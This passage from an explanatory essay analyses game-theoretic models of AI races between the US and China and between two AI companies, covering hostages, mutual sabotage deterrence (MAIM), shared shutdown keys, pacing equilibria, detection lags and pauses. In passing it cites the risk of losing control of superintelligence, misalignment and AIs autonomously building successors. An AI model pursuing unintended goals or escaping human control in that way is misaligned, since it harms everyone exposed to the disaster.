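Two rivals can also share a vulnerability to a single disaster, such as a loss of control over superintelligence. The risk of such a disaster can deter racing as a hostage does, but the disaster would harm the party that kept its promise as much as the one that broke it. Suppose each developer that races inflicts an expected harm of 2.4 on both. Holding back is again the best choice whatever the other does, but a developer that holds back while its rival races now gets −2.4 instead of the 0 it would get with hostages.

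The danger also deters only a developer that believes in it. If one developer thinks racing is a quarter as harmful as the other does, it expects 4.4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races. The worried developer still holds back, because a second racer would add to the danger. In the earlier superintelligence example the worried developer raced too, but there a second project added no danger. A hostage can deter both developers even if they disagree about the risks of AI. A government that considers superintelligence perfectly safe can still see that a rival might destroy its data centers. A common disaster does have the advantage that nobody can dismiss it as a bluff, because nobody has to decide to carry it out.

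*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a preprint on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), compares the two situations mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, it calculates how large a prize would justify a first strike:

prize = (cost of attacking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) / chance of success.

An attack succeeds if it destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. Suppose the attacker loses 1 by attacking and another 100 if the enemy retaliates. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 102 when the chance of success is 50%, or 910 when it is 10%. A state that can reliably strike back is therefore fairly safe while it waits.

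Like the commentator Hunter Ash, the preprint assumes that a country trailing in the AGI race could not retaliate against the winner. If the leader instead loses control of its system, the trailing country suffers the full damage too. Waiting protects it from neither outcome, so it has a strong reason to stop the leader before the race ends.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

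The threat begins with espionage and covert sabotage, such as interference that spoils a training run. If that fails, the rival can escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The other side can back down at each level before the rival moves to the next.

To use the threat of sabotage well, a state must see what its rival is building. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states can do this with their existing intelligence services. Security at most AI companies is lax, and frontier data centers are large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. States could add inspections later.

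The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and build their own successors. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing this. He expects a recursion to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Ordinary use of AI to assist human researchers would not cross the line.

MAIM doesn't require either side to trust the other, and its simplest version needs no treaty, because each side expects the other to act from self-preservation and already has some ability to spy and sabotage. A state acts before its rival's project is complete, so it doesn't have to survive an attack and then strike back, as in nuclear deterrence. A state that expects a rival to dominate it would have its own reason to carry out the threat, which partly answers the objection about hostages. Under a trigger strategy, the threat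 to race in response may not be credible if a joint race is too dangerous. The threat of sabotage avoids this weakness because sabotage stops one project without starting another.

In Williamson's terms, the arrangement starts as a threat, and its supporters hope it will become a commitment. They ask states to discuss red lines, accept inspections and leave AI projects exposed enough for rivals to disrupt them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect wary rivals to reject a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and they think deterrence would give states a reason to build the means to do both.

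### Whether sabotage would deter

A threat of sabotage deters a state from trying to build superintelligence if the state expects to do worse by trying than by holding back. Suppose that, compared with holding back, the state gains *V* if its rivals fail to stop it and loses *C* if they succeed. The threat then deters it when the chance of successful sabotage exceeds *V*/(*V* + *C*). The rivals need about a 91% chance of stopping the project if *V* is ten times *C*, and just over 50% if *V* and *C* are equal.

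Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses about as much by halting its own program as by having it sabotaged. A state that continues may therefore risk little more than one that halts, apart from the money it would waste if the program failed.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that sabotage would be likely enough to stop a project. Developers watch training runs closely and can restore the last good copy of a model after an attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises on superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, but the sabotage only slowed them down. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

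If sabotage can only delay a project, rivals would have to make failure more harmful by threatening other targets. MIRI uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which harms the state even if its project succeeds. Punishment could lower the required chance of success from 91% towards 50%, but it is more likely than denial to lead to war.

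Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. It might also choose safer methods if rivals directed their threats at the most dangerous ones. These are real benefits, but Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of the critics' point, because the state would still be racing towards superintelligence, even if more slowly or more carefully.

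#### Unclear red lines

Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI research can become autonomous gradually. A country can take many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. MIRI adds that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has worked without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Governments could clarify an ambiguous red line through talks, and could use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it had crossed one.

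The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. An attacker that takes down a power grid knows it has attacked, even if it doesn't know how the victim will respond, but a government whose companies automate a little more research each month may not think it has done anything provocative. Limited sabotage meant as a warning could look to that government like unprovoked aggression, especially if the two states have no shared understanding of the rules.

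Sabotage also works only if the rival discovers the recursion before it finishes. A rival that needs two months to discover a six-month recursion has four months left to act, but it would discover a three-week recursion too late. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years, while MIRI considers a much faster one plausible and would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. A state could monitor these more easily, but a limit on them would also delay many of AI's benefits.

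#### Hidden and dispersed computing power

A state might also conceal its project. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that it could train a model across many sites, build protected facilities underground, or move the work if a rival destroyed one site. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival state's progress would be harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

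Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but think it would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They add that a state would need a lot of time and money to hide or protect a frontier project, and that rivals could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. This argument is stronger for the next large data center than for chips that a state already has and might move.

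Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI points out that this plan is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a project that it needs inspections to see. The state could instead threaten targets that it can already see, including ones with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but the other government would have reason to resist this as blackmail.

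#### Escalation

A state may hesitate to carry out the threat because its rival can retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither country has the necessary ability to strike without using nuclear weapons.

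Hendrycks and Khoja respond that superintelligence would create these dangers anyway. Without agreed smaller steps to take first, a state that expected a rival to dominate it might attack, and a weaker AI power such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise consider preventive war especially likely if states cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

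This reply works best if leaders already believe that superintelligence would decide the balance of power. If they don't, states may not be drifting towards sabotage in the first place, which would leave MAIM with nothing to make safer, and a doctrine that presents data centers as military targets could make sabotage more likely. In April 2025 MIRI asked why no state had yet gone beyond export controls and threatened or sabotaged rival projects to stop AI progress. Leaders may not have believed in the danger, or may have thought it too distant to justify the risk of acting.

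#### Protection that erodes

MAIM also requires each state to remain vulnerable to sabotage, although each has good reasons to protect itself. When a company defends its models against ordinary criminals, it also makes them harder for a foreign government to sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further, calling for credible commitments to respond to theft of American models or attacks on AI infrastructure, for example with economic sanctions. If the United States followed this advice, a Chinese threat of sabotage would be less likely to succeed, and China would risk more by carrying it out.

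In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader who defends MAIM replies that states could deliberately stay vulnerable. They might agree to keep computing power at a few large sites, disclose how much they have and leave it without heavy protection. But rivals would have an incentive to cheat on this agreement too. A state that saw its rival's defences improving might also decide to attack while it still could. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves see MAIM as a stopgap for some years, until states can verify a more stable arrangement.

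### A game in which both sides sabotage

Root models sabotage as a policy that states adopt against each other. The one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the American and Chinese economies grow fastest if both governments cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

This is very different from what supporters of MAIM hope for. Their threat deters a state from crossing the red line only if staying behind it makes an attack less likely. In Root's one-round game, each side attacks regardless, so an honest party is as likely to lose its hostage as a cheat, and the threat does not deter cheating.

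Root finds that repetition adds to competition and instability, as do "wonder weapons" derived from AGI and the possibility of a preemptive strike, even though repetition lets each side offer to stop if the other does. One reason may be that governments care more about being ahead than about growth. In an invented example, each economy grows by 3 in a round, and a sabotage campaign reduces the saboteur's growth by 1 and its victim's by 2. Each government values its own growth plus some multiple of its lead in that round.

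| Weight on the lead | Sabotage alone | Both refrain | Both sabotage | Refrain while the other sabotages | Lowest discount factor at which a truce can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 12 | 3 | 0 | −9 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 102 | 3 | 0 | −99 | 0.97 |

Even fairly impatient governments can keep a truce when the lead matters only moderately. But if it matters enormously, as it might if AGI produced a decisive weapon, the growth they would lose later is too small to deter sabotage now. In Root's model, cooperation finally becomes possible because of shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). These disasters would harm all sides, so they would restrain only governments that took them seriously.

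### Jointly held keys

States could also create a hostage on purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which treaty signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them can halt another's AI development by withholding its key. In one possible design, a large group of chips would stop working unless the other signatories renewed its authorisation each month.

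Such a key could serve the same purpose as sabotage without malware or missiles. The holder would know that it could stop the declared chips, and could restart them if it had made a mistake. A state might therefore be more willing to use a key than to bomb a data center, and its rival would have less reason to retaliate with force. The keys would not work on hidden chips, so the parties would still have to count chips and look for secret facilities.

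Finke assumes in the rest of the analysis that signatories do not have this power. They would then comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations, which is a weak safeguard between parties that have not yet built a reputation for keeping AI agreements.

#### Who would hand over the first key

The state with the most advanced AI would risk the most. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a shutdown of all large data centers would interrupt a more valuable program in the United States. The two governments could activate both sets of keys at the same moment so that neither had to go first, but each would have to install its locks beforehand and convince the other that the locks worked. Each might also suspect the other of keeping a secret way around them.

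The states could start with one data center each and add others as they gained confidence in the locks. The first exchange would deter little, because a state could do without a single data center, but it would test the equipment. They might not want to lock everything, even eventually. In the earlier example, an honest party had a 20% chance of losing its hostage and would refuse to join if the hostage was worth more than 10. Locking only the largest training facilities might put enough at risk to deter cheating without making a wrongful shutdown unbearable.

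Governments would be most likely to exchange shutdown keys if they already wanted a limit on AI and feared secret cheating more than a wrongful shutdown. A government that expected to win a race would gain little from the exchange. A worried government might offer its key even if its rival did not, to signal that it was serious, but it would then be exposed to a rival that had given nothing in return.

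#### What would prevent misuse

The holder of a hostage should have nothing to gain from harming it, but the holder of a key could benefit from shutting down a rival's AI. A government might withhold authorisation during a trade dispute to gain an advantage, or just before an attack to disable AI systems used for defence. If each side can shut down the other's AI, the threat of retaliation in kind would discourage this, but it would not restrain a state that had little AI of its own to lose.

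The number of key holders matters too. Finke considers an agreement with 33 signatories, China and the members of NATO. If any one of them could stop a data center, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing a renewal, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal would be about 28% at each renewal. If a shutdown instead required a majority vote, NATO members could stop China's data centers but China could never stop theirs. Giving each side one key would avoid both problems, though each would still depend on the other's judgment.

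The parties could limit the damage by leaving hospitals, ordinary businesses and military systems outside the scheme, but a state could then move forbidden work into an exempt facility. They could require the holder of the shutdown keys to publish evidence of a breach, and to restore service after a fixed time unless other signatories agreed with the holder. This would protect an honest party, but a cheat could use the same procedure to resume work. Thieves who stole the keys could stop data centers on both sides.

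Withdrawal is another difficulty. Finke expects signatories to want a way out and recommends a four-month notice period, partly because builders have completed a frontier data center in about that time. If a departing state regained control of its chips when the notice expired, the keys would restrain it for only those four months. If it never regained control, it would have to permanently sign over part of its AI industry to a rival it had no reason to trust. Either way, the chips would remain on its territory, where its engineers could try to remove the locks, and the other side would have to notice and respond before they succeeded.

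## A model of two AI companies that can race or hold back

Hostages and sabotage threats deter racing by adding a penalty for it. Two AI companies might not need this added penalty if each could watch the other closely and change speed as soon as the other did. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when companies that care only about profit would then keep to a safe pace. Drew Fudenberg is the game theorist quoted earlier on repeated games, and Andrew Koh is an economist at Columbia University. The companies in their model choose their speed continuously rather than in rounds. There is no finish line, and the companies keep earning profits until a disaster, if one occurs, ends the industry.

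### How the model works

Each company develops at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability, *A*, is the total of its past speeds, so racing for two units of time adds 2. The more capable company sets the frontier. A safety threshold, *X*, stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, and rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Pacing means staying at the threshold by developing at speed *g*.

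A disaster is possible only while the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disaster arrives. It may stay constant or rise with *D*, the distance between the frontier and the threshold. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the companies have a 41% chance of surviving one unit of time above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems remain above the threshold until safety catches up.

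A company's profit at each moment is e raised to the power α*A* − β*B*, where *A* is its own capability and *B* its rival's. Development itself costs nothing.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How fast a company's profit grows with its own capability | 2 |
| β | How fast its profit falls as its rival's capability grows | 1 |
| r | Discount rate, which is higher for a less patient company | 3 |
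| g | Speed at which the safety threshold rises | 1/2 |

Because α is greater than β, each company earns more when both advance equally. A discount rate of 3 corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.05 over one unit of time, so one unit is a long time for these companies.

### Three levels of danger

Suppose the two companies are tied on the safety threshold. If both pace for ever, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β), or 0.5, and they face no danger. For each unit of current profit, this is worth

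1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

If both race, profits grow at α − β, or 1, but the hazard applies from the start. With a constant hazard, racing is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

The two are equal when λ is 0.5. In general, both companies do better by pacing if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both would get from racing.

A company gives up more profit growth when it slows down alone than when both companies slow down. If its rival will race regardless, slowing from 1 to g reduces the company's profit growth by (1 − g)α. In the example this is 1, twice what each company gives up when both slow down. A company that is ahead will therefore slow down against such a rival only if the hazard is above 1.

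| Hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give mutual racing from the threshold the same value. The table covers equilibria in which each company's speed depends only on the current position.

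Below 0.5, neither company wants an agreement, because both expect to earn more by racing even after allowing for the risk. Between 0.5 and 1, the companies are in a stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't occur as long as they can respond to each other instantly.

### What it costs to slow down alone

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in the middle range. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, with a slope of about 6.41, which makes the effective hazard 0.9. One company is on the threshold and leads its rival by 0.1. It slows to a speed of 0.5 while its rival races and catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival keeps racing, the leader starts racing again.

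The leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, 0.1504 during the slowdown and 0.1892 afterwards. It would have got 0.3448 by racing from the start. Slowing down alone lowers its payoff by only 1.5%, but that is enough to make racing the better reply to a rival that always races. This is a dynamic version of the first-round problem, in which both companies would be better off if they both paced, but neither gains by slowing down unless the other responds.

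If the rival joins the slowdown once it has caught up, the leader gets 0.3699, about 7% more than from racing. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of the rival joining is at least 17%, its belief threshold. By the same formulas, the threshold rises quickly with the size of the lead.

| Size of the lead | Lowest probability at which slowing down is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% |
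| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 48% |
| 0.3 | Not worthwhile even at 100% |

A company with a large lead has to hold back for longer before its rival catches up, and loses more profit in the meantime. The rival has a reason to keep racing until then, because slowing down would prolong the wait and make the leader less willing to hold back.

For companies that are already level, the risk comes from falling behind. If one holds back for 0.1 units of time while the other races, it ends up 0.05 behind. It can never catch up with a rival that keeps racing, and its profits are about 10% lower from then on.

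### Why a leader may race on before it waits

A leader that is above the threshold may keep racing for a while even though it intends to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, g is 0.9 and the hazard again rises with distance. Because safety advances almost as fast as the companies do, racing for 0.1 units of time puts the frontier only 0.01 further above the threshold, and a pause of about 0.011 would undo this. While it races, the leader keeps its lead and its profits grow. Once it pauses, the follower starts to catch up. A short race therefore adds little to the hazard at first, but as the hazard rises, the leader eventually does better to stop and let both the follower and safety catch up.

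With a constant hazard, a leader either waits immediately or never waits, because the danger doesn't grow as it advances. A rising hazard would be harder for two companies with no shared record to handle, because a leader that plans to stop soon looks the same as one that never will. In the model, the follower can tell them apart only because it already knows the leader's strategy.

Starting late can also make an agreement impossible. Tied companies above the threshold must stop completely until safety catches up, so they give up growth while the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9, waiting is better than racing only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Two racing companies would pass that point about 0.12 units of time after crossing the threshold. Beyond it, no threat can make them wait, because each can secure more by racing than it would get by waiting.

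### The threat of a race that never ends

A grim trigger is the permanent trigger strategy described earlier, with pacing as the agreed conduct. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two companies tied on the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if, at every capability level along the way, permanent pacing is worth at least as much to each company as mutual racing. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α.

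The first half of the proof shows that no agreement can last if it gives a company less than the payoff from mutual racing. A company that races from a tie always gets at least that much, because its rival cannot go faster than 1. The second half shows that a company that cheats gets only that payoff, because its rival immediately responds by racing. This threat is credible because racing is the best reply to racing when the hazard is below (1 − g)α.

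If a company responds instantly to a breach, its rival never gets the temptation payoff that made patience necessary in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a company gets 0.4 from pacing and 0.3448 from a breach, so the agreement holds. But racing is still an equilibrium, so the grim trigger doesn't help the companies start pacing.

The most profitable agreement is not always the safest. If the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the companies take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing. The threat of permanent racing also sustains this arrangement, but taking turns exposes the companies to a disaster that pacing would avoid. With the values in the example, the companies are too impatient for this equilibrium.

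### How long a breach can stay hidden

AI companies often have better models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the capability is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it brings neither profit nor danger. A company that breaks the agreement can therefore race for *L* units of time before its rival responds by racing too.

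Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9. While the rival still paces, the value of the cheat's profits, after discounting and allowing for disaster, shrinks at a rate of

r − α + βg + λ = 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4.

Once the rival races too, the rate is r − α + β + λ, or 2.9. The payoff from cheating, measured from when the first hidden model is deployed, is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

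The first term is what the cheat earns before its rival responds, and the second is what it earns afterwards. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the longest tolerable lag is the one at which B(L) equals 0.4. This requires e^(−2.4L) to be 0.232, and therefore

L = −ln(0.232)/2.4 ≈ 0.61.

Putting this back into the formula gives 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.4. The agreement holds with a lag of 0.5, when cheating is worth 0.395, but fails with a lag of 1, when cheating is worth 0.410. If the rival never responded, cheating would be worth 0.417.

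The rival responds to a breach after a lag of 0.61, by which time the cheating company is ahead by about 0.30. If both then race, the gap never closes. Compared with what each would earn if the other matched its capability, the cheating company's profits stay 36% higher and the victim's stay 46% lower. Racing in response can punish the cheating company by ending its safe growth, but it cannot remove the lead that company gained in secret.

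The tolerable lag depends heavily on how dangerous racing is.

| Constant hazard | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At 1 or more, a company does best to hold back even if its rival would never respond to a breach. Below 1, quick detection of breaches matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make an agreement worthwhile.

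These figures are useful for comparing cases, but they can't be used as a deadline for inspectors. If a unit of time is one year, the tolerable lag is about seven months, but the companies value profits a year away at only 5% of the same profits today. If a unit is ten years, their discount rate is a more ordinary 30% a year and the lag is about six years, but a joint race takes a decade to multiply profits by 2.7. Neither version closely resembles the AI industry.

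Real lags can be long. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. A company can also use a hidden model to speed up its own research. The formula assumes a fixed maximum speed, so cheating may become worthwhile sooner than it suggests. But a hidden model may be dangerous before anyone deploys it, which would make cheating less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company could shorten the lag.

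### Faster safety progress and greater patience

When safety advances faster, a paced company can grow faster, so racing offers less extra growth. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as strong as the second if the hazard rises at a steady or slowing rate with the frontier's distance from the threshold.

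With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium if g is below 0.1. Both racing and pacing are equilibria if g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and pacing is the only one above 0.55. The companies can also tolerate slower detection as g rises. The longest tolerable lag is 0.25 when g is 0.4 and 0.61 when g is 0.5, and they can tolerate any lag when g is 0.55 or above.

Safety research alone may still not rule out a race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the frontier's distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. This is because the frontier moves away from safety so slowly that a race stays fairly safe for a long time. With the example's profit and discount rates, both equilibria survive in the limit as safety's speed approaches the companies' top speed, if the slope of the hazard is between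 2 and 4.

Patience favors pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient company gives more weight to the greater dangers later in a race. When the hazard is constant, the danger doesn't grow, so patience doesn't change which equilibria exist. It still affects how much secrecy an agreement can survive, because an impatient company cares more about what it can earn before its rival responds. With a hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag falls from 0.98 at a discount rate of 2 to 0.61 at 3 and 0.29 at 6.

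### A race with no chance to respond

An older model shows how much that response matters. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), several teams each choose once how much safety to give up for speed, and then the race ends.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to its builder, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

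Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. With *n* teams, the cut also adds a risk of ε/*n*, because the team might have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e × n).

With two teams and μ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk rises to two thirds, because the leader knows how close its rival is and gives up most of its safety to stay ahead when the gap is small.

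Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that transparency makes pacing easier to sustain. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows a rival's ability before making its single choice knows how hard it must compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company sees its rival's conduct during the race and can match a slowdown or punish a breach. Teams in the older model cannot respond this way, so the danger falls only if the conditions of the race change, for example if there is less enmity or there are fewer teams.

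A company that can bind itself may also influence its rivals without waiting for their response. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company in their model that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot make such a commitment, because it can speed up again at any moment.

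### Stops that are permanent and rivals that never stop

Transparency helps less if companies cannot restart. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that each company advances at full speed until it stops for good, and that the danger ends once both have stopped. If each company can immediately see that the other has stopped, both stop no later than the point at which a company would want to stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. At that point, either can stop knowing that the other will see this and stop too.

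If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, each company would rather wait to stop until it knows the other has. When the news is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. If the news travels quickly, both are certain to stop eventually, but they may go further than if each could see the other stop instantly.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be a type that never stops, in a setting where two rational companies would gladly stop at once if each knew the other would. They find three levels of trust:

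- When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- At intermediate levels, the companies may stop immediately or race to disaster, and both are equilibria.
- When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever, and the probability falls towards zero as trust grows.

At intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection can undo an agreement to stop immediately, because each company then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Such an agreement may become possible again only when detection is faster still. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster detection never makes pacing harder to sustain. For companies with no record of cooperation, restraint they can reverse, such as a temporary slowdown, is therefore a safer first move than a permanent stop.

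### Which assumptions favor cooperation

Some of the assumptions in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* make restraint look harder than it may be. The companies count only their lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the companies also counted the harm to society. Racing costs nothing in the model, but a real company saves money by training fewer large models. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, although a company that slowed down could move researchers and computing power to safety. If this raised g from 0.5 to 0.55, the companies could sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.9 however long the detection lag.

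The danger also depends only on the leading company, so a company tied with a racing rival does not make itself safer by slowing down. If each advanced system added its own risk, one company's restraint would reduce the danger more.

Because a disaster is assumed to end both companies' profits, each has an interest in the other's restraint, but a company that holds back alone is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies race when the market is large enough, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. If a disaster ruined only the company that caused it, a cautious company would have something to gain by waiting. If the harm fell mainly on outsiders and left profits intact, neither company would have a selfish reason to hold back, however dangerous its work was to the public.

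Other assumptions favor cooperation, most of all the assumption that neither company can gain a decisive lead. A company that cheats earns higher profits, but its rival stays in business and can keep punishing it, which would not be possible after a decisive breakout.

Having only two companies also helps. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more companies increases both total speed and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* for stopping under instant observation extends to any number of companies, but each would have to watch all the others. In a group that paces under a grim trigger, one breach would also make every company race, including those that had kept the agreement.

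The model also leaves out new entrants. An outsider racing at full speed gains on two companies that pace at half speed. If it starts seven months of full-speed progress behind, it catches up after 14 months, and the agreement then restrains only the companies that signed it. Seven months is roughly the Chinese lag mentioned earlier. ChinaTalk argues that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American advances, so slower leaders would slow their followers too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to pace because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If either is right, two American leaders have more time, but not unlimited time, before an entrant breaks their agreement.

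The companies in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. A real company could cross a dangerous level without knowing it, and its rival might mistake the error for a deliberate breach. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that uncertainty can also encourage restraint, because companies may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, though this depends on another company taking the risk.

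Finally, the model assumes that both companies see the same hazard. Suppose instead that one puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The optimist expects 0.417 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races. The worried company then races too, since slowing down would not make it any safer. If the optimist puts the hazard at 0.6, both prefer pacing, but the optimist will cheat if the detection lag exceeds 0.09, while the other company will tolerate a lag of up to 0.61. The optimist's limit therefore determines how quickly each company must be able to detect a breach.

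## Models of a pause between two states

Governments could go further than pacing and stop frontier development for a few years. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed such a pause in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training takes place only in audited clusters. *A short summary of AI 2040* argues against a permanent pause because it would probably collapse within years or decades, and because the risk that someone would build superintelligence in secret would grow the longer it lasted.

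In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when two countries would keep a pause voluntarily. Gan concludes that even a pause both countries want at first can become too expensive to police, because each has less and less time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

### Why the response window shrinks

In the model, a follower is six months behind a leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower draws near. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than six months. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, and diffusion at first contributes *u* times as much progress as that research, then

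catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

The ratio is 1 without diffusion and 2 when *u* is about 3.9. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate that the follower would need about 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. The model fits this estimate only if 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but they go on installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year at a given level of capability. A secret program that starts later in the pause therefore runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.61 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.74 months if it cheated after two. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own program.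 The window shrinks as the pause goes on, but an observer who watched only the two countries' best models would see no change.

### How much monitoring a pause needs

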